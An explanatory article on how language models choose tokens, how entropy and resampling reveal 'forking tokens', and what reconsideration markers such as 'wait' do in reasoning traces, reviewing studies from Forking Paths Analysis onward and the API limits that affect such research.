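# Alternative Tokens and Self-Correction in Language Models: What "Wait" Signals and How a Forced Token Changes the Answer

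## How a language model picks each token and writes a reasoning trace

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and writes one of them. The finished text does not show the alternatives, even when one was nearly as probable as the one written and would have led to a different answer.

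Researchers study those alternatives to find out how settled an answer was before the model reached it. They also study words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually", which newer models scatter through the long stretches of working they write before answering. These reconsideration markers suggest that the model is about to re-examine what it has just written, but whether it does so has to be tested. The two topics are connected because "wait" is itself a token, and the model also gave some probability to other tokens at that position.

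### From scores to probabilities

At any moment the model's input is its context: all the text so far, the user's and its own. From the context the network computes one number for each vocabulary entry, called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable token, but logits can be negative and they add up to nothing in particular. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

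Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a positive number that the person running the model chooses. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1. The result is the next-token distribution.

Suppose a model has written "The current year is" and its vocabulary has only four tokens. With made-up logits, the calculation goes as follows.

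| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 | 0.865 |
| 2021 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 | 0.117 |
| 2023 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| not | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 | 0.002 |

At temperature 1, a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Halving the temperature doubles every logit before the exponential, so the same token becomes 7.4 times as probable as the other. Temperature only rescales the logits at the last step, so it doesn't change the order of the tokens or anything the network computed earlier.

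### Choosing one token

The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, which is "2024" in the example. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the model writes "2021" in about 24 of 100 runs at temperature 1 and about 12 of 100 at temperature 0.5.

In a real vocabulary, thousands of very improbable tokens together hold a noticeable share of the probability, and sampling one of them can derail a sentence. Two common rules exclude them. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2, the example leaves "2024" at 0.731 and "2021" at 0.269. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities reach a total of p. With p = 0.9, that set has three tokens at temperature 1, because the first two reach only 0.881, and two tokens at temperature 0.5. The phrase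 "top-k alternatives" refers instead to the k most probable tokens that an experimenter reads off at a position, whatever rule the model used to pick one.

A single number, the entropy, measures how widely the distribution is spread:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A peaked distribution over four tokens, with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, has an entropy of 0.24 bits. A flat distribution, with probability 0.25 for each token, has 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens. The year example has 1.37 bits at temperature 1 and 0.66 bits at temperature 0.5, so an entropy figure means little without the temperature.

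### Why one token binds the rest

The token the rule picks goes into the context, and the network computes the next distribution from this longer context. Ordinary generation never goes back to erase a token. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how a single token can determine a model's answer well before the model states it. Asked who the current British head of state is, a model may write "The current year is 2021" or "The current year is 2024" as it reasons. Elizabeth II died in September 2022, so the first sentence leads to Queen Elizabeth and the second to King Charles.

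The probability of the answer itself can therefore be a misleading measure of how certain a model was. The last tokens of a response depend so heavily on the earlier ones that, as Bigelow and colleagues point out, their probability is often close to 100% whichever path the text took. In the invented example above, the name Elizabeth looks certain after "2021", and the name Charles looks certain after "2024". The uncertainty was in the choice of year, where "2021" had a probability of 0.237.

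Replacing a single token, such as an adjective or a comma, usually changes the wording of a text but not its conclusion. The exceptions are called forking tokens, and they take some work to find. Once a model has written the wrong year, it can correct the error only by writing more text.

### Reasoning models and how developers train them

Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Further training produces a reasoning model, which Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines as a model that outputs an intermediate trace, working through a task step by step before it answers. He warns against taking the word "reasoning" to mean that the model reasons the way people do.

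One way to produce a model that writes reasoning traces is to fine-tune it on worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. Training adjusts the network so that each token in those solutions becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The network learns the style of the examples as well as their method, so if "wait" appears often in the examples, the new model will also write it often.

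The other way is reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Raschka describes the method DeepSeek published with R1, about four months after OpenAI popularised reasoning models with o1. The model attempts a maths or programming problem. A program then checks the result, using algebra software for maths and a compiler or tests for code, and returns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second reward covers the format of the response. Developers can apply this procedure to a model already trained on traces or directly to a base model, which is called zero-RL.

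The reward does not score the trace. DeepSeek tried using the intermediate steps as a training signal, but according to Raschka, this did not help. Training on the reward still changes the trace, because it makes the tokens of successful outputs more probable, including those in the trace. A "wait" in a successful output therefore becomes more probable whether or not it helped produce the answer. It is unclear how much of the habit of writing "wait" comes from this stage and how much the base model already had.

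Rewards on the final output were enough, Raschka reports, for models to start explaining, backtracking and correcting themselves. He describes the resulting "aha" moments as ones in which the model "realizes that it made a mistake". That may be a fair description, but it takes for granted what an experiment would have to show. Here is a short invented trace of the kind in question:

> The question asks for the current British head of state. The current year is 2021, so that is Queen Elizabeth II. Wait, Elizabeth II died in September 2022, and the year may well be later than 2021. Then the head of state is Charles III. I will answer King Charles III.

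The word "wait" appears to mark reconsideration here, since a check follows and the answer changes. But the model might have gone on to mention the death in 2022 without the word, in which case "wait" was a stylistic addition to a correction already under way. In other traces, the same word might be followed by a check that changes nothing, or by no check at all.

A different token might have changed the answer. If the model had written "2024" instead of "2021", it would probably have reached Charles directly and given the same final answer without having to correct itself. If it had written "So" instead of "Wait", it might have stopped at Elizabeth. In that case, "Wait" affected the final answer more than the year did, although the year looks like the obvious token to change. Reading the trace cannot confirm either prediction, because it shows only what followed the tokens the model wrote.

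### Prefilling and resampling

Two techniques show where the other paths lead. One is prefilling, which means supplying the beginning of the model's output and letting the model continue from there. The network processes a prefilled sentence as context, just as it would its own earlier output. An experimenter can prefill "The current year is 2021" and see what the model writes next, or copy the trace above up to the full stop before "Wait" and add "So" instead.

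Resampling means generating many continuations from the same fixed beginning and counting how often each answer results. The shares of the answers form the outcome distribution at that position. The continuations must be sampled, since greedy decoding would in principle return the same text each time, and the shares hold only for the temperature used. The shares also have sampling error, so small shifts between neighbouring tokens can easily be noise. If the true share of an answer is 50%, the standard error is 9 percentage points with 30 continuations and 5 with 100.

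Bigelow and colleagues first generate one complete response and record the most probable alternative tokens at every position. They then cut the response off at one position, append one of the alternatives, and sample a batch of continuations from there. A second language model extracts the final answer from each continuation. The procedure requires token probabilities to choose the alternatives and an interface that can continue a response from the middle, but it doesn't change the weights the model learned in training.

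Counting how often a model writes "wait" requires only a visible trace. Reading or altering the network's internal activations requires access to the model's weights. Resampling from the user's question alone, with no prefilled text, works on any model that can be queried repeatedly. It shows the overall spread of answers but not where in the text they diverged.

### What the commercial models allow in late 2026

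In 2024 commercial interfaces still offered most of this. Bigelow and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 using token probabilities from OpenAI's interface. Interfaces return these as "logprobs", the natural logarithms of the probabilities, so 0.644 appears as −0.44. They typically cover only the few most likely tokens, so an entropy computed from them leaves out the less likely ones.

OpenAI has since withdrawn logprobs from its reasoning models. A user's post in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the GPT-5 series' error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In January 2026, a developer reported in a thread on *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models did return logprobs when reasoning effort was set to "none", but then there was no trace to study. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't support logprobs,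 custom temperature and top-p values, or the "none" setting. The November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't announce the return of any of these.

Google also introduced logprobs and then dropped them from newer models, but it did so faster. Dong (2025) presented them as a new feature of the Gemini models in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* in July 2025. A year later, a developer, J_Kvt, asked whether their absence was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply on Google's forum was that the interface was working as intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models". They still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in September 2026 Google (2026) restricted the 2.5 models to people who had used them before.

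Anthropic and Google have also stopped accepting prefilled responses on recent models. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefilling to developers for purposes such as getting output in a fixed format. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, a request that contains a prefilled response now returns an error on the company's current models, and developers must also leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. Gemini 3.6 Flash rejects any request that ends in the model's own turn, and the vendor EvoLink (2026) reports that Google applies this rule to every later model.

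*[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes* objects that nobody can properly reproduce a study done under locked and undisclosed sampling settings. The objection is sound for work on alternative tokens, because the share of runs that write "2021" depends directly on the temperature. An outsider who cannot learn the temperature cannot tell what that share measures.

Reasoning traces are a little easier to get, though seldom in full. Developers receive Claude's reasoning as encrypted blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that competitors could otherwise use the reasoning to train their own models, a practice called distillation. On Claude Fable 5.2, the interface also checks that each block comes back with the same instructions and messages that preceded it, so researchers can't hold a trace fixed and change what came before it. The Gemini 3 models return only the final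 output by default, with summaries of their thinking as an option, according to Google's Japanese-language guide *Gemini が考えています*. Researchers can't use a summary to count markers, because it may not keep the original wording.

Unlike the other companies, DeepSeek returns its V4 models' traces in readable form, according to its *Thinking Mode* page. The same page says that in thinking mode the interface accepts a temperature setting but ignores it without returning an error. Someone who sets the temperature near zero to get greedy output will receive text generated under some other setting and may never notice.

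These limits don't apply when a developer publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1. Anyone with suitable hardware can then read the full next-token distribution at every position, set the temperature, write any text into the trace and inspect the activations. But the results describe the open models, and for the most part only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can now directly test how far they carry over to Claude, GPT or Gemini.

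## Finding uncertain positions from the model's own probabilities

The least compute-intensive way to look for forking tokens uses a single response and the probabilities the model computed while writing it. At every position, the experimenter records the top-k alternatives, the entropy, and the gap between the two highest probabilities. The experimenter then looks more closely at the positions with the highest entropy or the smallest gap. With an open model, the experimenter can also use an existing trace, because one pass of the network over it gives the distribution at every position.

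Entropy and the gap can rank positions differently. If two tokens tie at one position with a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit and the gap is zero. If one token at another position has 0.70 and thirty others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.35 bits and the gap is 0.69. Ranking by entropy puts the second position above the tie, although the model clearly favours one token there, while ranking by gap puts the tie first. The tie also takes less work to follow up, because there is only one alternative to try.

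If an interface returns only the top k probabilities, the experimenter can calculate entropy by treating all the missing probability as one extra token. The result is never higher than the true entropy.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) use a third ranking, which scores each position by how much entropy rises from the previous token and counts any fall as zero. Entropy often stays high for several tokens after a real decision, so the top positions in a ranking by raw entropy can be mostly tokens that follow a single choice.

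### The high-entropy minority

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba and Tsinghua University ran Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B on questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy at more than a million positions. Just over half the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% had more than 0.672. If the logarithms are natural, as in most software, 0.672 is about 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss between two tokens.

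They then averaged the entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times. Connectives such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because" had the highest averages, along with words that open a step in a derivation, such as "suppose" and "define". Word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas had the lowest. The same word can still have low entropy in one sentence and high entropy in another. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that high-entropy tokens frequently have low-entropy counterparts with the same word stem.

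Ordinary reinforcement learning updates the model's weights using every token of a response. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues updated the weights using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives the accuracy in percent, first for training on all tokens and then for training on the top 20%.

| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
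|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 |

Training on the other 80% alone led to a substantial decline. The advantage of the top 20% grows with model size and is close to zero at 8 billion parameters. The 32B model's responses also became longer, from about 5,850 to 7,230 tokens on average, so some of its gain may come from writing out more reasoning. Nearly all the evidence is from Qwen models and mathematics. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with Llama-3.1-8B, but its scores were much lower and they found the result less convincing.

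Calling all high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" assumes that replacing any one of them could change the answer. The training result can't show this. It shows that these positions together carry most of the useful training signal, but nobody replaced any of the tokens to see whether the answers changed.

### What later work found

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four models trained by reinforcement learning with the three base models they came from, token by token on the same text. Each trained model's choice of token differed from its base model's at only about 1 to 4% of positions, and the base model's entropy there was 7.6 to 12.6 times as high as elsewhere. When they replaced the base model's token with the trained model's choice at just those positions, the base model matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. Substituting random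 tokens from the top 20 alternatives did not improve on the base model's accuracy.

A further test swapped in the trained model's token wherever entropy exceeded 1.2, regardless of whether the two models disagreed. This matched the trained model's performance on one pair, came close on another, and improved substantially on the base model in the remaining two. Entropy was a good guide to where the important choices were, but it didn't indicate which token to pick, since the substitutes still came from the trained model.

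Other results are less favourable. *Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) found that SimpleRL, a conservative training method, mostly changed predictions where the base model was uncertain, while DAPO, a less constrained one, also overrode many confident predictions. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) selected tokens for training by how unusual their distributions were, and this picked roughly equal numbers of high- and low-entropy tokens. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) trains on both groups but constrains them differently.

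*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most tokens used to plan the next stage of a solution have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used this way. Many of the others affect only the phrasing.

Zhou and colleagues tested the screen by resampling. For each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems, they generated one solution and picked five positions from the top tenth of entropy rises and five from the bottom tenth. They then resampled the rest of the solution 16 times from each position. The number of distinct final answers, divided by 16, averaged 0.63 for the large rises and 0.47 for the small ones.

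The difference is in the expected direction, but 0.47 is high for the bottom group. Every continuation contains later choices, so answers vary wherever the text is cut. The bottom group can also include quite uncertain positions, because a drop from very high to high entropy counts as zero.

### Synonyms and rare alternatives

Entropy counts every token as a separate outcome, even when several mean the same thing. Suppose the next token is "company" with probability 0.48, "company's" with 0.42, "firm" with 0.06 and something else with 0.04. The entropy is 1.46 bits, higher than in the year example, where the choice of token decided the answer. Merging the three words for a company lowers the entropy to 0.24 bits.

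Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, use "company" and "company's" as their example of this error and built a detector to remove such cases. Their models had to decide whether two figures in financial documents refer to the same fact, so the final answer is yes or no. The detector works as follows:

1. Generate a response by greedy decoding and take the five positions with the highest entropy.
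2. At each position, substitute each of the three most probable alternatives in turn.
3. Sample ten continuations after each substitute, at temperature 0.7.
4. Keep the position if, for at least one substitute, more than half the continuations end in a different answer from the original response.

This takes 150 continuations per response. In one example, the positions that matter include a choice between "2024" and "2023" and one between "different" and "consistent". In a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, the connectives "but", "if" and "because" were still among the most frequent tokens the detector kept. In a model first fine-tuned on worked solutions, more of the kept tokens were words specific to the task, such as "different" and "annual".

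However, the detector has no control group, because it never samples continuations of the original token, some of which might also change the answer at temperature 0.7. It also can't recover a position that the entropy screen missed. Pang and colleagues illustrate the fault in entropy screening with a case study but don't report how often it occurs.

Discarding every pair that looks synonymous would also be rash. The Qwen Pilot Team replaced about 29 tokens in each of a trained model's responses with the base model's choices, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 25.5% to below 8.3%. Most of the substitutes were plausible, and many looked interchangeable with the originals to a human reader. The experiment changed too many tokens per response to show that a single synonym can reverse an answer, but it suggests that people can't reliably judge whether two words are equivalent just by reading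 them.

The opposite error is to skip a position because its entropy is low. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 0.97, "Wait" has 0.02 and a third token has 0.01. The entropy is only 0.22 bits, but if every continuation after the leading token gives a wrong answer and every continuation after "Wait" gives the right one, forcing "Wait" corrects the answer.

In normal sampling, the outcome distribution before a position is the average of the distributions after each possible token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. An alternative with probability 0.02 can therefore account for at most 2% of the answers. Low entropy limits how much of the model's ordinary variation comes from that position, but not how much a forced token can change the answer. Over a hundred positions where "Wait" has probability 0.02, the chance of sampling it at least once is 87%.

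*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives "wait", "however" and "perhaps" as examples of improbable tokens that start a new line of reasoning. On average, these have higher probabilities than improbable tokens that are out of place, such as "cost" in a mathematical argument. The paper's method therefore discards any token with less than 2% of the leading token's probability. In the example above, the cut-off is 0.0194, which narrowly keeps "Wait" and discards the third token.

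### Tokens that shift when the model learns the outcome

Instead of entropy, He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, measured how the probability of each written token changes when the model learns whether the answer was right. They took 400 traces, four for each of 100 mathematics problems, and left the text fixed. Then they computed the probability of every token again with a verdict added to the prompt, which described the solution either as correct and brilliant or as incorrect and terrible. The shift of token yᵢ is

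zᵢ = log p(yᵢ | question, verdict, earlier tokens) − log p(yᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

A shift of 0.1 makes a token about 10% more probable. Some 8 to 10% of tokens shifted by more than 0.05 under both praise and condemnation, and 91 to 96% of those moved in the same direction both times, even though the verdicts were opposites. The shifts are a poor indicator of which tokens helped produce a right answer. He and colleagues interpret the size of a shift as sensitivity to the added context, which they call counterfactual sensitivity.

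"The", "But", "So", "Let" and "Wait" are all near the top of their lists of tokens with large shifts. The lists give raw counts, which favour common words. Dividing each count by how often the word occurs corrects for this, and their counts for the "correct" verdict are enough to do this approximately. The last column below leaves out shifts between 0.01 and 0.1 because they give no counts for that range.

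| Token | Shifts above 0.1, up or down | Shifts below 0.01 | Large shifts as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 12,980 | 66,152 | 16% |
| But | 6,242 | 10,247 | 38% |
| So | 6,888 | 12,780 | 35% |
| Wait | 3,539 | at most 9,029 | at least 28% |
| 1 | 1,591 | 152,042 | 1% |

"The" has by far the highest number of large shifts, but "But" and "So" shift more than twice as often per occurrence. Lists of high-entropy words also need to be corrected for how often each word occurs. The Qwen Pilot Team found "the" among the most frequent tokens at positions that reinforcement learning had changed, although training had barely affected the great majority of its occurrences.

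He and colleagues regard most of the sensitive words as replaceable surface wording. Reducing the words' weight in training by up to a fifth raised Qwen3-1.7B's AIME 2025 score to 43.6%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning. This is hard to reconcile with the study of high-entropy tokens, where training on largely the same connectives and leaving out the formulas improved results. The two studies selected tokens by different measures and used models of different sizes, which may explain part of the conflict. The words may still matter, because in He and colleagues' own ablations, cutting their weight by half or more made training collapse, and increasing it slightly also beat the ordinary method. These results don't show whether replacing a particular "Wait" would change an answer.

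### Choosing k, grouping tokens and moving to resampling

Computing the gap requires only k = 2, while k = 5 is a reasonable default for choosing substitutes. In the four pairs that Akgül and colleagues studied, 97 to 99% of the tokens that the trained model preferred over the base model's first choice were among the base model's top five. A rare but consequential "Wait" may rank lower, so it is worth recording 20 or more alternatives where possible and then applying the 2% cut-off.

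Selecting a fixed share of positions, such as the top 20%, is convenient but can select too many in one response and too few in another. *SPINE* (2025) avoids this by setting a separate threshold for each response from the histogram of its entropies. *ARES* (2025) takes the top 5% and keeps only those on a list of words that a GPT model judged relevant to reasoning. The list excludes digits, so it could miss a token that decides the answer, such as the year in the example of the British head of state.

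An experimenter can group equivalent tokens by ignoring capitals and leading spaces and joining inflected forms, then add up the probabilities in each group and recompute the entropy. Grouping by spelling is unreliable, because "is" and "isn't" look alike but mean opposite things, and a token may be only the first piece of a word. It is safer to let the model write a few more words after each alternative and compare the phrases.

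Screening is enough for comparing how uncertain two models are, or for shortlisting positions. A claim that a particular token decided the answer requires resampling, with the original token included as a control. Resampling at a few randomly chosen low-entropy positions also helps. If replacing tokens there changes the answer as often as it does at the shortlisted positions, the screen isn't working.

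The shortlist is useful mainly because it reduces computation. Testing three substitutes with ten continuations each takes 150 continuations for five positions and 150,000 for all positions in a 5,000-token trace. Forking Paths Analysis, a method by Bigelow and colleagues, samples from every position, so it can also find forks where the entropy is low.

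## Finding the tokens that decide the answer by resampling

Bigelow and colleagues designed Forking Paths Analysis to test their Forking Tokens Hypothesis, the idea that replacing one token with another probable one can greatly change the outcome.

### Measuring where each token leads

Bigelow and colleagues start with a single response generated by greedy decoding, the base path. At each position, they take every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, including the one in the base path, and sample 30 continuations after each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash extracts the final answers, and the researchers then compute one outcome distribution for each token and one for the position as a whole.

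For token w at position t, with S continuations, the two distributions are

o(t, w) = (1/S) Σₛ R(s)

o(t) = Σ_w p(w) · o(t, w)

R(s) is a list with a 1 for the answer that continuation s reached and a 0 for every other answer. p(w) is the probability of token w. The second sum leaves out the rarer tokens, so its weights have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

Bigelow and colleagues' formula for o(t, w) also weights each sampled continuation by its own probability. Probable continuations already turn up more often in a sampled batch, so this weight counts the probability twice. The plain average is an unbiased estimate of the expectation, while the weight would be correct in a sum over every possible continuation. Weighting the samples would also let the shortest continuations dominate. At an average probability of 0.8 per token, a continuation 50 tokens longer than another would carry about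 one seventy-thousandth of its weight.

Suppose the base path contains token A, with probability 0.7, and the only alternative is B, with probability 0.3. Continuations of A reach answer X in 27 of 30 runs, and continuations of B reach it in 6 of 30. The remaining runs all reach answer Y.

| | Share of X | Share of Y |
|---|---|---|
| After A | 27/30 = 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After B | 6/30 = 0.20 | 0.80 |
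| Position as a whole | 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.69 | 0.31 |

The analysis compares two distributions by their Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. For A and B, this distance is √(0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.99, and the largest possible value is 1.41.

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original study, gives the sampling variance of an answer's share at a position as Σ_w p(w)² · o(1 − o)/S, where o is the answer's share after token w. In the example, the 0.69 share has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so its 95% margin is about 9 points either way. The 70-point difference between A and B has a standard error of 9 points, so it is too large to be sampling noise.

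### Detecting sudden changes along the path

To find the positions where o(t) jumps, Bigelow and colleagues first compute its distance from the starting distribution at each position, y(t) = d(o(0), o(t)). A Bayesian change-point model then splits this series into straight-line segments and estimates the probability of a break at each position. They count a path as having a change point if having at least one break is nine times as probable as having none, or 90% probable.

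Reducing the distribution to one number, y(t), can hide a change. If the answers start out evenly split between X and Y, a distribution that is all X and one that is all Y are both 0.71 away from the start, so a jump from one to the other would not change y(t).

The method can also detect false change points, because the software rescales each series and can make tiny movements in a nearly flat one look like real shifts. Bigelow and colleagues suppressed these false detections by adding random noise and tuning a setting by hand, so their counts of change points depend partly on that tuning.

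### Survival analysis

A change point shows where the path that the model wrote became settled. Survival analysis estimates how likely the model was to leave that path for a different outcome. The hazard at a position is the total probability of the alternatives that would have shifted the outcome distribution by more than a threshold ε:

h(t) = Σ_w p(w) · [d(o(t, w), o(t, w*)) > ε]

Here w* is the token in the base path, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The main results use ε = 0.6, so at least 42% of the answers have to change. In the example, the distance of 0.99 exceeds the threshold, so the hazard is B's probability, 0.3. If B had led to X in 15 of 30 runs, the distance would have been 0.57 and the hazard zero, although B would still have cut X's share from 90% to 50%.

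The paper then prints the survival function as

S(t) = 1 − Πₜ′ h(t′)

This can't be right. With a hazard of 2% at every token, it gives 0.98 after one token and 0.9996 after two, so survival would rise as the risks accumulate. The standard form multiplies the chances of getting past each position:

S(t) = Πₜ′ (1 − h(t′))

A hazard of 2% per token now gives a survival probability of 0.98 after one token, 0.96 after two and 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13 after 100, so small risks at individual tokens compound into a large risk over the whole path. The curves that Bigelow and colleagues plot fall along the path. The printed formula cannot produce a falling curve, so the mistake is probably in the text and not in their calculations.

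The 5% floor also affects the hazard, because the analysis never samples tokens below it. It would miss the "Wait" in the earlier example, which had a probability of 0.02 and would have corrected the answer. Tracing rare reconsideration markers requires a lower floor and more computation.

### What the analysis found in GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 predates reasoning models and wrote short step-by-step answers when prompted. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they include the clearest published examples of forking tokens.

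One question depends on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the leading answer is Robin Tunney, which is correct. At token 34, the base path names Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and almost every continuation from there gives her as the answer. Continuations from "Robin" at the same position have a completely different outcome distribution. When asked for its confidence after the finished response, the model reported close to 100% confidence in the wrong answer.

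In a word problem about electricity, the model's final answer depends largely on the token after "weekly consumption". An opening parenthesis leads mostly to $3,528, and the word "by" leads mostly to $504. The first amount is seven times the second, so the token probably affected whether the model multiplied by the days of the week once more. Both answers are wrong. The correct answer, 21, was the most probable one at the start but disappeared partway through.

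The table gives the results for 30 questions per task.

| Task | What the model had to do | Paths with a change point | Mean survival at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice maths | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Maths word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
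| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The 63% for LastLetter is higher than the share of paths in which a token before the answer decides it. In many of those paths, the outcome stays uncertain until the model writes the answer itself, so the jump to one option happens there.

The survival rates need even more caution. In CoinFlip, most outcome distributions are nearly constant from the first token, yet mean survival is only 0.20. If 80% of sampled responses moved to a distribution at least 42 points away, the answers could not have been so settled at the start. The discrepancy probably arises because the calculation adds up hazards only along the base path. A sampled response soon leaves that path at a token that doesn't affect the answer, and the later hazards may not apply to it. The survival rates therefore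 probably make changes in the final answer look more common than they are.

The correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a change point was close to zero and slightly positive, and many of the clearest change points were at tokens the model was very likely to write. Improbable tokens therefore did not explain the forks. The number of change points in a path was also unrelated to its survival rate.

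Analyzing each path took about a million tokens, which cost about $2 at the time. Bigelow and colleagues found that 10 to 20 continuations per token would have given nearly the same number of change points as 30. Even so, the number of tokens grows roughly with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more positions and the continuations are longer on average. For a reasoning trace of 4,200 tokens, 30 continuations from every position would take about 265 million tokens, even if only one token per position passed the 5% floor.

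### How much of the movement is noise

The original study described GPT-3.5's uncertainty as considerably more chaotic than its confident final answers suggest. *Forking Fast*, produced by Goodfire's autonomous research agent Silico under human direction, attributes much of this apparent chaos to small samples. It tests two open models with 8 billion parameters on 100 multiple-choice questions. It resamples Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and a version of Llama fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces at every sentence.

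The outcome distribution fluctuates along the whole path when it is estimated from 20 continuations per token, but with 1,000 it is smooth almost everywhere except at a few forks, where it changes abruptly. The difference between independent batches shrank in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations per token, as expected if the model's true outcome distribution is fixed and only the sampling varies. Most tokens therefore have very little effect on the answer, and an isolated spike in a curve drawn from 20 or 30 continuations is weak evidence of a fork.

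Neighbouring positions have nearly the same distribution, so pooling their samples reduces noise. The method first looks for change points and then pools only between them, so it doesn't average across a fork. For Llama, sampling at every fourth token, pooling was as good as drawing 5 times as many continuations when there were 5 per position, and 3.3 times as many when there were 30. With 100 per position, pooling gave no gain.

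Skipping positions also reduces computation, but it misses forks. With 30 continuations per position, the share of answers assigned wrongly near forks rose from 0.067 when sampling every fourth token to 0.094 at every eighth and 0.159 at every sixteenth. At the largest forks, smoothed shares were slightly less accurate than raw ones. A sensible compromise is to scan the path at wide intervals, then sample every token around any shift and report unsmoothed shares there.

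Anyone repeating this with the Python library ruptures should check that any custom cost function inherits from the right class. If it doesn't, the library uses its default cost function instead and still returns change points without a warning.

### Token-by-token results from reasoning models

A post on the forum LessWrong, *token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples*, applies token-level resampling to Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. Its author took traces that had ended in a correct answer to questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, kept each trace fixed up to each token in turn, and sampled 20 continuations from that point.

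In an anatomy question, the success rate rose from about 30% to about 80% when the model wrote that something was "anterior and lateral to this muscle". The first token of that phrase, "anterior", had a probability of only 14%. In a second trace, the success rate rose from 5–15% to 30–50% when the model mentioned a study of isotopes in animal teeth, and to nearly 100% when it wrote that the study had found the animals were not local. In a third trace, the success rate rose from about 30% to 80–100% when the model named "Option H", although it had written little to support that choice.

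With 20 continuations, the 95% margin is about ±20 points at a true rate of 30%, ±22 at 50% and ±18 at 80%. The post gives 15 points, which is too narrow for 95%. For the 50-point rise in the first example, the margin is about ±27 points, so the true rise could be anywhere from 23 to 77 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole jump, and the higher rate also lasted for many tokens.

If the token "anterior" caused the whole jump, the other tokens would have led to the right answer about 22% of the time, since 0.14 × 80% + 0.86 × 22% is about 30%. The model could evidently produce the fact but usually didn't, and its answer depended heavily on whether it did. The post doesn't report resampling from a rival token, so the 22% figure is an untested deduction.

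The author scanned the traces at 100-token intervals and hand-picked the three most interesting, so these examples can't show how common such jumps are. The author also chose correct traces, and a trace that starts with 30% success and ends in the right answer has to climb to nearly 100% somewhere, so the examples are informative only because the climb is so steep.

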